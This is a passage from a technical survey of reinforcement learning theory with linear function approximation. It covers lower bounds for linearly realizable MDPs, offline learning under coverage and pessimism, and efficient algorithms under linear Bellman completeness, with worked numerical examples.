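This condition is weaker than one that covers every function in the class, but it is harder to check in advance because the estimates depend on the data and the exploration bonuses. It also still uses the worst error over all states and actions. In a one-step problem there is no later estimate to back up, so the condition becomes ordinary reward misspecification, which nearly orthogonal features satisfy. Measuring errors only for the estimates the learner produces therefore doesn't by itself remove the threshold of Du and colleagues. Hong and colleagues contrast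 their condition with that of Li and Yang (2024), who control the error on the states and actions that policies visit.

### Exactly linear Q∗

Du and colleagues left open the case where Q∗ is exactly linear and nothing is assumed about any other function. This assumption is enough in fully deterministic MDPs, where an algorithm that Wen and Van Roy gave in 2013 chooses a suboptimal action at most d times, however many episodes it plays.

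Weisz and colleagues proved that a little randomness is enough to make the worst-case number of queries exponential in either d or H. This holds even when the learner has a generative model, knows φ, and knows that Q∗ is linear.

The construction has k ≈ e^(d/128) actions. Each action a has a unit vector v_a, and the vectors of any two different actions have an inner product of at most ¼ in absolute value. One secret action a∗ is the best choice in every state. Taking it gives a reward and leads to a state with no further reward. Before the last level, any other action gives no reward and leads one level deeper into a tree, except that repeating an earlier action ends the episode without a reward. On the last level, a wrong action gives a reward of 1 with probability at most ε, and 0 otherwise.

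After a wrong action, the best continuation is to take a∗ at the next step, so the value of the wrong action must equal the value of a∗ one step later. But Q∗ is linear with weights built from v_{a∗}, and a wrong action's vector has only a small inner product with v_{a∗}. Both requirements can hold only if the values shrink geometrically with depth, by a factor of about 1.5 per step. At the first step a∗ is better than any other action by at least ¼, and the signal remaining at the last step is ε = 1/(3 × 1.5ᴴ).

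The features must also not reveal a∗. Weisz and colleagues scale the feature vector of each action as if that action were the best one, so the same features fit every possible choice of a∗. The learner can identify a∗ only by happening to try it among the k actions or by observing the rare rewards on the last level, which takes about 1/ε queries.

With 3,000 features and H = 50, there are about 15 billion actions, and a wrong action on the last level yields a reward less than once in a billion tries. Finding a policy within 0.07 of the best then takes more than 100 million queries. This result does not contradict Wen and Van Roy, because a single query would reveal each tiny mean reward exactly if the last-level rewards were deterministic.

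Weisz and colleagues also analysed LSVI when only Q∗ is linear. With well-chosen query points, the error grows by a factor of at most 2 + √(2d) per step, and about H⁵(2d)^(H+1)/ε² queries suffice for a policy within ε of the best. The number of queries is polynomial in d for a fixed short horizon. With d = 50 the factor is 12, so ten steps can multiply an error by up to about 6 × 10¹⁰. A concurrent paper on fixed datasets gives an exponential lower bound, using a construction in which values also shrink geometrically.

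The proof uses exponentially many actions, but a large action set alone does not make a problem hard. When Q^π is linear for every policy, the simulator-based method of Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz requires only polynomially many queries, regardless of the number of actions. The proof also relies on an exponentially small difference between the best action and the others at the last step, which raised the question of whether a larger difference would help.

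### A constant gap between actions

The gap of an MDP is the smallest difference, over all states, between the value of the best action and that of any worse one. With a simulator, a constant gap lets the learner find the best action in every state from polynomially many samples. The learner starts at the last step and estimates Q∗ there to within less than half the gap, which is accurate enough to identify the best action in every state. At the step before, it tries an action and then plays the best action it has already identified, so its data are unbiased samples of Q∗. Errors therefore do not pass from one step to another.

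Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021) showed in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* that this fails online. Their MDP has m actions, an ordinary state ā for each action a, and a terminal state. As before, the actions have nearly orthogonal vectors v_a, and one secret action a∗ is best in every state except the terminal one. The inner products are now at most 1/6 in absolute value, which allows m to be about e^(d/288).

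In state ā, taking a different action b that is not a∗ leads to state b̄ with probability

p = ⟨v_a, v_b⟩ + 1/3,

and otherwise to the terminal state. It also costs p/3. Taking a∗ in state b̄ pays ⟨v_b, v_{a∗}⟩ + 1/3 and ends the game. The value of b in state ā is therefore

−p/3 + p(⟨v_b, v_{a∗}⟩ + 1/3) = p⟨v_b, v_{a∗}⟩.

This is linear in the features p·v_b, with weight vector v_{a∗}. The features do not depend on a∗, because p involves only a and b. Additional features handle repeated actions and the terminal state. The gap is at least 1/24.

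The values no longer need to shrink geometrically, because the probability of survival shrinks instead. Since p is between 1/6 and ½, at least half of the remaining episodes end at each step if the learner does not play a∗. Before the last step, neither the rewards nor the transitions of wrong actions depend on a∗. The last-step rewards do, but with H = 50 the learner reaches that step on average at most once in about 6 × 10¹⁴ episodes. The learner could instead guess a∗, but with 6,000 features there are more than a billion actions to choose from.

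This MDP is easy with a simulator, because the learner can query the last step directly. Each reward there is a known linear function of v_{a∗}, so about d well-chosen queries determine the weights. Online learning therefore needs exponentially more samples than learning with a simulator in this MDP, although in tabular problems the best sample complexities are nearly the same.

The lower bound depends on policies that almost always do well but very rarely lose a lot. Wang and colleagues give two conditions that exclude such policies and, together with a constant gap and linear Q∗, make polynomially many episodes sufficient for any number of actions. Under one condition, for every policy and step, the mean squared loss V∗ − V^π over the states the policy visits is at most a constant times the square of the mean loss. If a policy loses 1 with probability one in a million and nothing otherwise,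 the ratio is a million. The other condition similarly limits the fourth moments of the features, and Gaussian features satisfy it. In the hard MDP, both constants are exponentially large for some policies.

With a simulator, another assumption makes efficient learning possible without a gap. Shariff and Szepesvári (2020) assume that every feature vector is a weighted average of those of polynomially many core state-action pairs, which resembles the anchor condition of Yang and Wang. Neither the 2020 nor the 2021 lower bound settled what happens when the number of actions is only polynomial.

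### Linear Q-functions for every policy

Linearity of Q^π for every policy π neither implies zero inherent Bellman error (completeness) nor follows from it. Adding features always preserves this linearity but can break completeness. Under the linearity assumption, policy iteration with a simulator finds a near-optimal policy in polynomial time. Later versions need only the ability to return to states the learner has already visited. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026) credits a 2023 paper by Weisz and co-authors with the first online algorithm that needs only polynomially many samples. Like ELEANOR, that algorithm relies on global optimism, and nobody knows how to run it efficiently. A 2025 algorithm by Mhammedi instead calls a classification routine, which may have to solve an NP-hard problem.

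Stale data is the obstacle to an efficient online method. Policy iteration estimates Q^π from returns, the total rewards the learner collected after a state-action pair. When the policy changes, the old returns come from a policy the learner no longer follows. With a simulator, the learner can go back to the same pair and collect new returns, but online it may never see the same state twice.

Ke and colleagues avoid the problem when transitions are deterministic. Starting states and rewards may still be random. The basic version of their algorithm stores a dataset for each step and counts a state-action pair as covered if √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) is below a threshold. In each episode it does the following:

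1. In a state with at least one uncovered action, it takes such an action. In all other states it takes the action with the highest estimated value.
2. After the episode, it finds the last step at which it took an uncovered action. It stores that pair with the total reward from there to the end, and discards everything else.
3. Once a state has no uncovered actions left, it freezes the value estimates there, using only the data available when this first happened.

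After a stored pair, the episode passed only through states with frozen estimates, where the policy never changes again. Since transitions are deterministic, every later policy the algorithm produces follows the same path from that pair. The stored return therefore remains a valid sample of Q^π for the current policy, and an ordinary linear regression can use all the data.

The argument fails when transitions are random, because a second visit to the same pair could lead to a state where the policy is still changing. Ke and colleagues leave that case open.

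A refined version of the algorithm runs several accuracy levels at once. Its regret over K episodes is

Õ(√(d²H⁶K) + √d·H²κK),

where κ is the largest error of the linear fit to any Q^π. The factor √d appears again in the approximation term. For d = 20, H = 10 and κ = 0, the bound is 20,000√K without constants and logarithms, and it drops below the trivial bound of 10K after 4 million episodes. If κ = 0.01, the approximation term alone is about 4.5 per episode out of a possible 10.

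Deterministic transitions with random starting states are common in standard test problems, including many simulated control tasks and Atari games without added randomness. Ke and colleagues ran the basic version on two simple tasks, cart-pole balancing and an inverted pendulum. Freezing performed better than a variant that re-estimated values from all the data. The experiment used only two small tasks and five random seeds, so it is a check that the idea works in practice and gives little evidence about harder problems.

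### Linear Q-functions for some policies

In *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability*, Karimi and Tan (2025) studied an assumption between linear Q∗ and linear Q^π for all policies. They assume that Q^π is linear for every policy in a given set, and the learner only has to do nearly as well as the best policy in that set. In their main example, the set contains all policies greedy with respect to a linear function of a second, known feature map.

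Even with a generative model and two actions per state, this problem is NP-hard for an accuracy of 0.05 or better. The proof translates instances of MAX-3SAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses of a logical formula as possible, into MDPs of this kind. A fast algorithm for these MDPs would therefore also solve an NP-hard version of MAX-3SAT fast.

A second result covers softmax policies, which choose each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of a linear score. If no randomised algorithm can solve 3SAT in less than exponential time, then the running time for this set of policies must be nearly exponential in the cube root of d. Both results concern computing time and do not rule out learning from few samples. They make it unlikely that the efficient algorithms for linear Q^π would still work efficiently if linearity held only for the kinds of policies that learners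 normally use.

The table lists the known results by assumption and by how the learner gets its data. "Exponential" means that some MDPs require a number of samples exponential in d or H.

| Assumption | Data access | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Linear MDP, error ζ in total variation | Online | Polynomial samples and time; extra loss of about ζdH² per episode |
| Inherent Bellman error ℐ | Online | Polynomial samples; extra loss of about √d·ℐ per step |
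| Transition probabilities linear up to about √(H/d) each | Known transitions | Exponential |
| Every Q^π linear up to about √(H/d) | Known transitions | Exponential |
| Every Q^π linear up to a small ε | Simulator | Polynomial; loss of order √d·ε, leaving out powers of the horizon |
| Q∗ linear up to ε with k nonzero weights | Online | Polynomial samples for fixed k; loss of about 2Hε |
| Best policy linear | Known transitions | Exponential |
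| Q∗ linear, deterministic rewards and transitions | Online | Polynomial samples |
| Q∗ linear | Simulator | Exponential, with exponentially many actions |
| Q∗ linear, constant gap | Simulator | Polynomial samples |
| Q∗ linear, constant gap | Online | Exponential, with exponentially many actions |
| Every Q^π linear | Online | Polynomial samples, but no efficient algorithm known |
| Every Q^π linear, deterministic transitions | Online | Polynomial samples and time |
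| Q^π linear for a given set of greedy policies | Simulator | NP-hard to compute |

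## 2019 to 2026: learning from a fixed dataset

A learner that has only a fixed dataset, such as a hospital's treatment records, cannot try an action to see what happens, so its success depends on the dataset's coverage rather than on exploration. In 2019 Chen and Jiang left open whether a learner can succeed with few samples when its function class contains the target function and the data has reasonable coverage, or whether it also needs completeness. Later work showed that completeness matters a great deal for linear features.

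### Coverage of every policy and of one policy

Let Gₕ be the average of φφᵀ over the data at step h. With n transitions at that step, the regression matrix Λₕ is about nGₕ. The eigenvalues of Gₕ measure how much data there is in each feature direction. Because feature vectors have length at most 1, these eigenvalues add up to at most 1, so the smallest is at most 1/d.

All-policy coverage requires the smallest eigenvalue to be close to this limit. If it equals 1/d, then φᵀGₕ⁻¹φ is at most d for every state-action pair, and regression is accurate in every direction. Mhammedi and colleagues note that linear Bellman completeness is enough for sample-efficient learning from such exploratory data. But real datasets rarely have such coverage; few driving records, for example, include a car going over a cliff.

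Single-policy coverage concerns only the directions that one reference policy π visits. If φ̄ₕ is the average feature vector of π at step h, the coverage parameter is

C^π = Σₕ √(φ̄ₕᵀGₕ⁻¹φ̄ₕ).

A stricter version averages √(φᵀGₕ⁻¹φ) over the visited pairs instead of averaging the features first. Suppose π chooses with equal probability between actions with features (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), and all the data have features (1, 0). The average feature vector is (0.6, 0), so this step adds 0.6 to C^π. The stricter version becomes infinite because both actions have a nonzero second feature, which is always zero in the data.

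The aim changes too. With single-policy coverage, a learner tries to do about as well as the covered policy, which need not be the best one (*A Tutorial*, 2025).

### Good coverage and linear values are not enough

*What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) proved that estimating the value of a given policy can take on the order of (d/2)ᴴ samples, even when Q^π is linear for every policy π and the smallest eigenvalue of Gₕ is exactly 1/d at every step.

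Take d = 50 and H = 10. Each step has 25 ordinary states and one special state, and there are two actions. From an ordinary state, the first action leads to the special state of the next step, and the second leads to the next step's ordinary state with the same number. The special state always leads to the next special state. The 50 ordinary state-action pairs at each step have the 50 coordinate vectors as their features. The special state has the features

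(e₁ + … + e₂₅)/5

for both actions, where e₁, …, e₂₅ belong to the first action in the 25 ordinary states. The data are spread evenly over the ordinary pairs, so they cover every feature direction equally, but they never include the special state.

The episode starts in the special state. In one version of the MDP, all rewards average zero. In the other, the special state gives a reward of 0.8 at step 1, 0.16 at step 2 and so on, for a total of 1. The data from the two versions differ only at the last step, where ordinary states give a reward of +1 or −1. The average of these rewards is zero in the first version and 5⁻¹⁰, or about one ten-millionth, in the second. Detecting such a small bias takes about 10¹⁴ samples, although the MDP has only 260 states.

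The same example makes it hard to find a good policy. If the learner must first choose between a sure reward of 0.5 and entering this MDP, it has to know which version of the MDP it faces to choose well. Policy iteration with a simulator would avoid the problem by collecting fresh returns, which a fixed dataset does not allow.

### How an error grows, and how completeness stops it

The growth is easy to follow in least-squares policy evaluation, which is LSVI with the maximum over next actions replaced by the evaluated policy's action.

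1. Suppose the estimated value of the special state at step h+1 is too high by e.
2. At step h, the first action in each of the 25 ordinary states leads there, so all 25 regression targets are too high by e, and so are the weights w₁, …, w₂₅.
3. The prediction for the special state at step h is (w₁ + … + w₂₅)/5, which is too high by 25e/5 = 5e.

Each step back multiplies the error by 5, or √(d/2) in general, so after nine steps an error of 0.001 grows to about 2,000. The estimate is correct on average, but its variance is exponential in H, and the lower bound rules out any better estimator.

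Completeness would prevent the error from growing in step 3. The exact backup at the special state is its reward plus the value of the next special state, so an overestimate of e should raise the backup by e. The regression raises it by 5e because the backup of the wrong estimate is not linear. That backup rises by e at both the 25 ordinary pairs and the special state, but a linear function that rises by e at the ordinary pairs has to rise by 5e at the special state. If the class were complete, one weight vector would fit the backup everywhere, including at pairs outside the data, and an error of e would contribute at most e at the previous step. Fresh regression errors would add up over the episode, and a number of samples polynomial in d and H would suffice.

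Wang, Foster and Kakade also give a condition on the data that suffices without completeness. After one transition from the data, the features that the policy visits must be close to the data distribution at the next step. The example violates this condition because half of the transitions lead to the special state.

Requiring concentrability would ensure that the dataset includes the special state. However, according to *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026), Foster and colleagues proved in 2022 that concentrability and realizability together are still not enough for general function classes. Xie and Jiang obtained a positive result under a stricter form of concentrability.

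### Pessimistic value iteration

Completeness keeps the regressions accurate where data are plentiful. With partial coverage, the learner must also avoid being misled where data are scarce. Consider a single decision in which one action has mean reward 0.5 and appears 10,000 times in the data, while a hundred others have mean reward 0 and appear once each. If the reward noise has standard deviation 1, the highest observed reward among those hundred actions will be about 2.5. A greedy learner will almost always pick one of them, and it cannot discover its mistake by trying the action again.

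Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this effect spurious correlation, because the same noise determines both the estimate and the choice of action. Their remedy for linear MDPs, pessimistic value iteration, is LSVI-UCB with the sign of the bonus reversed:

Qₕ(s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀwₕ − β√(φ(s,a)ᵀΛₕ⁻¹φ(s,a)),

cut off below at 0 and above at the largest reward still available. The algorithm goes through the dataset once, from the last step to the first, and returns the greedy policy. In the one-step example, a penalty of 3/√(number of samples) lowers the good action's score to about 0.47. A worthless action then wins only if its single observed reward exceeds 3.47, which happens for at least one of the hundred in about one dataset out of 40.

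The proof starts from an identity for the loss of the greedy policy π̂. Write 𝒯Q for the exact backup of the next step's estimate. Then

loss ≤ Σₕ E_π̂[Qₕ − 𝒯Qₕ₊₁] + Σₕ E_π∗[𝒯Qₕ₊₁ − Qₕ],

where the first sum follows the learner's policy and the second follows the best policy π∗. The first sum is the dangerous one, since π̂ seeks out overestimates. If the penalty exceeds the regression error everywhere, Qₕ is never above the exact backup and the first sum is at most zero. In the second sum, each gap is at most twice the penalty. With β of order dH, for the same reason as in LSVI-UCB, this gives

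loss ≤ 2β Σₕ E_π∗[√(φₕᵀΛₕ⁻¹φₕ)].

The bound depends only on the state-action pairs that the best policy visits, so the dataset can cover other pairs poorly. The learner does not need to know which pairs the best policy visits. The actions in the data can be chosen in any way, as long as the rewards and next states come from the MDP. The learned policy can therefore be much better than the policy that collected the data.

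If K episodes cover features in proportion to how often the best policy visits them, the square root averages about √(d/K), and the loss is of order d^(3/2)H²/√K, the same order as LSVI-UCB's regret per episode. For d = 20 and H = 10, ignoring constants and logarithms, the loss falls to 1 out of a possible 10 after 80 million episodes.

Jin, Yang and Wang also prove that no algorithm can improve on the sum Σₕ E_π∗[√(φₕᵀΛₕ⁻¹φₕ)] by more than a constant factor in the worst case, so any larger improvement must come from the factor β. If the learner uses a separate share of the episodes for each step, the value estimate in each regression no longer depends on that regression's data, and β drops from order dH to order √d·H. Each regression then has only K/H episodes, so the net gain is a factor of √(d/H), which is about 1.4 here.

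### Low inherent Bellman error with one covered policy

The penalty is as non-linear as a bonus, so this proof does not carry over from linear MDPs to complete linear classes. Until 2024 nobody had a guarantee for such classes under single-policy coverage, even with ℐ = 0. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, gave a polynomial-time algorithm whose policy π̂ satisfies, for every reference policy π,

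V^π − V^π̂ ≤ C^π · poly(d, H) · (√ℐ + 1/√n)

on average, where n is now the size of the whole dataset. (They also divide by n in defining Gₕ, which raises C^π by a factor of √H if every step has the same amount of data.)

The algorithm alternates between two parts. The critic takes a policy and finds the most pessimistic linear Q-functions consistent with the data. Its constraints are almost the same as ELEANOR's, but it minimises the value of the first state, whereas ELEANOR maximises it. Its regression targets also use the given policy's next action instead of the best one. This makes the targets linear in the weights, so the problem is convex and a standard solver can handle it.

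The actor sums the weight vectors from all earlier rounds, adds Gaussian noise, and takes the action with the highest resulting score. The critic then evaluates this policy. After enough rounds, the algorithm returns one of the policies at random.

### Where the square root comes from

The critic requires the backup of a linear function under the actor's policy to be nearly linear. Low inherent Bellman error guarantees this only for backups that take the maximum over actions. When ℐ = 0, that guarantee extends to greedy policies without ties, by the earlier argument that compares the backups of V_w and V_{w+εv} for a tiny ε and divides the difference by ε. When ℐ is positive, each of the two backups may be off by ℐ, and dividing by a tiny ε makes that error very large.

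Noise in the policy solves this. If the actor adds noise of size σ to its weights, its choice probabilities change smoothly with the weights, and Golowich and Moitra show that the error in the backup is only about ℐ/σ, times powers of d. Softmax policies, which an earlier actor-critic method used, are also smooth, but their backups need not be linear even when ℐ = 0. The noise itself costs about σ, because the actor sometimes takes an inferior action. For ℐ = 0.0001, and leaving out all other factors, the two costs are:

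| Noise σ | Cost of noise | Backup error ℐ/σ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.101 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.101 |

The best choice is σ = √ℐ, and the total is then 2√ℐ.

The full bound contains a term of at least d^(3/2)H²√ℐ, which is about 8,900√ℐ when d = 20 and H = 10. With rewards of at most 1 per step, this term exceeds the largest possible loss of 10 once ℐ is above roughly one in a million. The theorem is therefore useful mainly for its rate and for the case ℐ = 0.

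### Why no algorithm does better

Golowich and Moitra prove that the square root is unavoidable even with only two steps, two features and four actions. The following version of their example leaves out constant factors and again uses ℐ = 0.0001. Rewards come only at step 2 and are linear in the features with weights (θ₁, θ₂). The data determine θ₂, which is positive, but not θ₁, which may be +1 or −1.

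At step 1 the learner has two actions that the data do not distinguish. One leads to safe states, where some action has features (0, ζ). The reference policy goes there and takes it, so its average features lie in the direction that the data cover. The other leads to two kinds of risky state with equal probability:

| State | One action | Other action |
|---|---|---|
| Risky, first kind | (1, ζ) | (−1, −ζ) |
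| Risky, second kind | (−1, ζ) | (1, −ζ) |

In all of them, ζ is drawn uniformly from the 100 values 0.0001, 0.0002, ..., 0.01. An adversary who knows the algorithm can make it enter the risky states at least half the time.

The learner could still match the reference policy there by always taking the action with +ζ, because the entries +1 and −1 would cancel between the two kinds of state and leave (0, ζ) on average. Let p(ζ) be the probability that the learner takes this action. If p differs between the two kinds of state, the first entries do not cancel, and the adversary can make the learner lose by choosing the sign of θ₁. So suppose p is the same for both. At ζ = 0, the two kinds are the same state with the same two actions, so p(0) = ½.

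If p stays near ½ for the larger values of ζ, the learner gives up most of a reward of order 0.01. If p rises towards 1, the adversary can replace ζ by ζ − 0.0001 in one kind of state wherever p rises, which an inherent Bellman error of 0.0001 allows. The first entries then no longer cancel, leaving a remainder equal to the rise in p between neighbouring values of ζ. These rises add up to about ½, so their average over the 100 values is 0.005, and the sign of θ₁ again turns this into a loss.

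Either way, the loss is of order 0.01, which is √ℐ. The dataset has the same distribution in every version of the MDP, so more data would not help.

ELEANOR, which can gather its own data, has a loss proportional to ℐ, while the loss with a fixed dataset scales with √ℐ. Ignoring other factors, an error of 0.0001 leads to a loss on the order of 0.0001 online and 0.01 with a fixed dataset, and halving the offline loss requires features with a quarter of the error. Golowich and Moitra point out that value iteration on a fixed dataset also achieves linear scaling if the data cover the whole state space, so the square root comes from gaps in the data that the algorithm cannot fill.

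The reference policy in this proof is far from optimal, since the best policy would use the sign of θ₁ and earn about 1. Golowich and Moitra leave open whether linear scaling is possible when the data cover an optimal policy.

### Coverage when only one value function is linear

Pessimistic value iteration and Golowich and Moitra's algorithm both rely on completeness, at least approximately. Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, ask what coverage should mean without it, when the task is to evaluate one policy in a discounted MDP and only that policy's Q-function is linear. They study LSTDQ, a method that avoids repeated backups by solving Aθ = b once, with

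A = E[φ(φ − γφ′)ᵀ] and b = E[φr],

where φ′ is the feature vector of the next state and the policy's action there.

Earlier analyses measured the difficulty by the inverse of A's smallest singular value. This number changes when someone multiplies all features by a constant, and it ignores where episodes start. Amortila and colleagues replace it with

C = (1−γ)² φ₀ᵀA⁻¹GA⁻ᵀφ₀,

where φ₀ is the average feature vector at the start and G the average of φφᵀ over the data. For large n, the error in the policy's value is of order V_max/(1−γ) · √(C/n), where V_max is the largest possible value. To interpret C, fit the best linear prediction of φ′ from φ, use it to simulate how the features evolve from φ₀, and ask how well the data cover the resulting average. If the class is complete, the linear prediction is exact and C reduces to the usual coverage of the policy's true average features.

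The two-state example from 1996, with features 1 and 2 and uniform data, shows the difference. The best linear prediction of the next feature is 1.2 times the current one, and A = 2.5 − 3γ. For episodes that start in x₁ with γ = 0.83, the usual coverage parameter is only 1.3, but C is about 720. At γ = 5/6, A is zero and LSTDQ fails despite the uniform data. At γ = 0.9, C is only about 0.6 and LSTDQ works again, although repeated least-squares backups diverge.

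### Approximate Q∗ beyond linear classes

For general function classes, even completeness is not enough under partial coverage. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q∗-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) constructs MDPs where the data cover the best policy well and a class of only four functions contains Q∗ and is closed under the backup. The learner first chooses between two actions, one of which has a chance of immediate reward that is higher by a small amount Δ. The better action leads to a large group of states and then to a place where the action in the data is the right one. The other action leads to a second large group and then to a place where the right action never appears in the data.

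Every function in the class gives all states in both groups the same value, so the learner cannot tell the groups apart by knowing Q∗ almost exactly. It can instead compare the immediate rewards, which takes about 1/Δ² samples, or wait until the same intermediate state appears in two transitions, one into it and one out of it, which takes about √S samples. With a trillion states and Δ = 0.001, either method needs about a million samples.

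This does not contradict Golowich and Moitra's guarantee. Their argument works by comparing linear functions with slightly different weights, and a class of four isolated functions contains no such pairs.

Liu, Snyder and Wei therefore split the loss into the error in estimating Q∗ and the difficulty of choosing a safe policy when several candidates for Q∗ remain. Completeness helps with the estimation. A gap between the best action and the others can make the choice easier, as can a penalty for departing from a given reference policy. With such a penalty, their method needs on the order of 1/ε² samples, while the best earlier bound was 1/ε⁴. For ε = 0.01, this means 10⁴ instead of 10⁸, before other factors. The same analysis gives the first sample bounds for Conservative Q-Learning with function approximation. Conservative Q-Learning is a widely used algorithm that lowers its value estimates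 for actions outside the data.

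## 2020 to 2026: the search for fast algorithms under linear Bellman completeness

When ℐ = 0, ELEANOR, OLIVE and GOLF find near-optimal policies from polynomially many episodes, but each has to solve non-convex optimisation problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. In linear MDPs, LSVI-UCB needs only polynomially many samples and runs in polynomial time. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions*, cite results showing that if only Q∗ is linear, fast learning is impossible unless NP = RP, which most computer scientists doubt. Linear Bellman completeness is a weaker assumption than a linear MDP but a stronger one than linear Q∗ alone.

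The open question is whether an algorithm can learn an ε-optimal policy when the number of samples and the running time are both polynomial in d, H and 1/ε. The learner may compare the actions in a state it has reached, but it cannot search through all states.

Plain LSVI would be enough if the data covered every relevant feature direction. The hard part is collecting such data efficiently, which researchers have done in several special cases since 2020.

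### FRANCIS: random rewards instead of bonuses

Zanette, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Efficient Reward-Agnostic Navigation with Linear Value Iteration*, gave the first polynomial-time algorithm, FRANCIS. It ignores the real rewards while it explores, and works forwards through the episode. To collect data at step h, it repeats the following:

1. Draw a random vector ξ from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance σΛₕ⁻¹.
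2. Treat φₕ(s,a)ᵀξ as the reward at step h, set all earlier rewards to zero, and run LSVI on the data from earlier steps to find a policy for this made-up reward.
3. Play the policy and store the transition at step h.

Because of the factor Λₕ⁻¹, ξ tends to be large in directions with little data, so the policies explore those directions. The artificial reward is linear and LSVI adds no bonus or cap, so LSVI backs up only linear functions.

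Once exploration ends, LSVI can use the stored transitions for any linear reward function, even one that an adversary picks after seeing the data. With real rewards between 0 and 1 per step, FRANCIS needs about d³H⁵/ε² episodes, compared with d²H⁴/ε² for ELEANOR. FRANCIS also tolerates a small positive ℐ.

The extra assumption is that policies can reach every feature direction. Zanette and colleagues measure this with the explorability coefficient

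ν = min over steps h and unit vectors θ of max over π of |E_π[φₕ]ᵀθ|,

and, for total rewards of order 1, their theorem requires ε to be at most about ν/√d. The reason is that LSVI's guarantee limits the length of ξ to 1, so σ has to start small, at about 1/d. FRANCIS doubles σ whenever the least covered direction has twice as much data as before. If policies can hardly reach some direction, σ stays too small for the random rewards to guide exploration.

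In the walk on a line, always moving right reaches the features (1, 0) with certainty and always moving left reaches (0, 1), so ν is 0.71 for any number of states. FRANCIS therefore learns the walk in polynomial time.

Suppose that each move succeeds only with probability ½ and otherwise leaves the state unchanged. The two features still give ℐ = 0, but with H = 31 the learner reaches the outermost state at the last step with probability at most 2⁻³⁰. Every policy's value is therefore within two billionths of the best. Yet ν is below 10⁻⁹, and the theorem requires around 10²⁴ episodes.

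Zanette and colleagues show that some dependence on ν is unavoidable if hard-to-reach states can have very large rewards. Their argument does not apply under ordinary bounds on the rewards, and they left removing the assumption involving ν to later work.

### Bonuses with linear backups

Golowich and Moitra went back to bonuses and looked for ones that preserve linearity. Completeness guarantees that E[V_w(s′)] is linear in the features for every V_w(s) = max over a of φ(s,a)ᵀw. Sums, differences and averages of such functions have the same property, so an algorithm can safely use them as bonuses. One candidate is

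F(s) = E[ max over a of φ(s,a)ᵀw ], with w drawn from a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Λ⁻¹.

If a state has two actions whose features differ by Δ, then F(s) = √(ΔᵀΛ⁻¹Δ)/√(2π), or about 0.4 times the usual uncertainty in direction Δ. F is a bonus for the state rather than for an action, and it measures how uncertain the comparison between the actions is. In the three-state example where LSVI-UCB's bonus broke optimism, every state has a single action, so F is zero and does not cause this problem.

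But F needs a cap, because the bonus at each step must exceed the regression error there, and the regression targets include all later bonuses. Without a cap, the bonus at step 1 has to be exponentially large in H. Cutting values off at H, as LSVI-UCB does, would again break linearity.

Golowich and Moitra imitate a cap with three maxima. Take a poorly covered direction u and a well-covered direction v, and let

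G(s; u, v) = V_u(s) + V_v(s) − V_{u+v}(s).

With two actions, G is the smaller of |uᵀΔ| and |vᵀΔ| if uᵀΔ and vᵀΔ have opposite signs, and zero otherwise. Adding up G(s; ±βu, ±v) over the four choices of sign gives

2 · min{ β|uᵀΔ|, |vᵀΔ| }.

If |uᵀΔ| = 0.01 and |vᵀΔ| = 0.5, this sum grows with β until β = 50 and then stays at 1. The minimum caps the sum, but the sum is still a combination of functions V_w, so its backup is linear. The complete bonus also includes a multiple of F for the poorly covered directions.

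With more actions, the best u and v depend on the features available in the state. The bonus must use the same vectors in every state to keep its backup linear, so Golowich and Moitra average over random u and v. The features of A actions span at most A dimensions, and within that space a random pair is close enough to the best one with probability about ε^O(A). The bonus must be multiplied by the inverse of this probability to compensate.

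This makes the number of samples and the running time (HdA/ε)^O(A), which is polynomial for any fixed number of actions. For d = 20, H = 10, ε = 0.5 and an exponent of exactly A, the formula gives 640,000 for two actions and about 10³⁶ for ten.

The algorithm works with random transitions and does not need every direction to be reachable. Golowich and Moitra knew of no other reinforcement learning problem where polynomial dependence on the number of actions is possible but a natural method for two actions fails to extend to more. They posed the challenge of improving the bound or proving that no algorithm can.

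### Deterministic transitions and noise outside the data

*Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics* (Wu, Sekhari and colleagues, 2024) gives an efficient algorithm for large action sets when transitions are deterministic. It allows random rewards and random starting states. Earlier algorithms for deterministic transitions also required deterministic rewards or a fixed starting state, among other conditions.

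Their algorithm fits the reward and the next-state value in separate regressions. If a visited state-action pair always leads to the same next state s′, the estimated value of s′ is an exact backup. By completeness, some weight vector fits all such targets perfectly, so the fitted weights give exact predictions for every pair whose features lie in the span of those already seen. For example, after visits to pairs with features (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the prediction for (0.6, 0.8, 0) is exact. The prediction for (0, 0, 1) could be anything, because that vector lies outside the span.

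To explore, the algorithm adds Gaussian noise to the next-value weights only in directions orthogonal to all the features seen so far at that step. Wu and colleagues call this null-space randomisation. The noise must outweigh the errors carried back from later steps, so its size grows exponentially towards the start of the episode. In ordinary randomised LSVI, noise of this size would ruin the estimates everywhere.

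Here the noise only affects pairs outside the span. Whenever an episode visits one, the span at that step gains a dimension, which can happen in at most dH episodes. For d = 20 and H = 10, that is 200 episodes with a loss of at most 10 each. If the learner knows the reward function, its regret is therefore about dH², or 2,000, up to logarithms. Noisy rewards bring back a term that grows with √K, and the full bound is

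Õ(d^(5/2)H^(5/2) + d²H^(3/2)√K).

The growing term is about 12,600√K in this example, roughly six times ELEANOR's.

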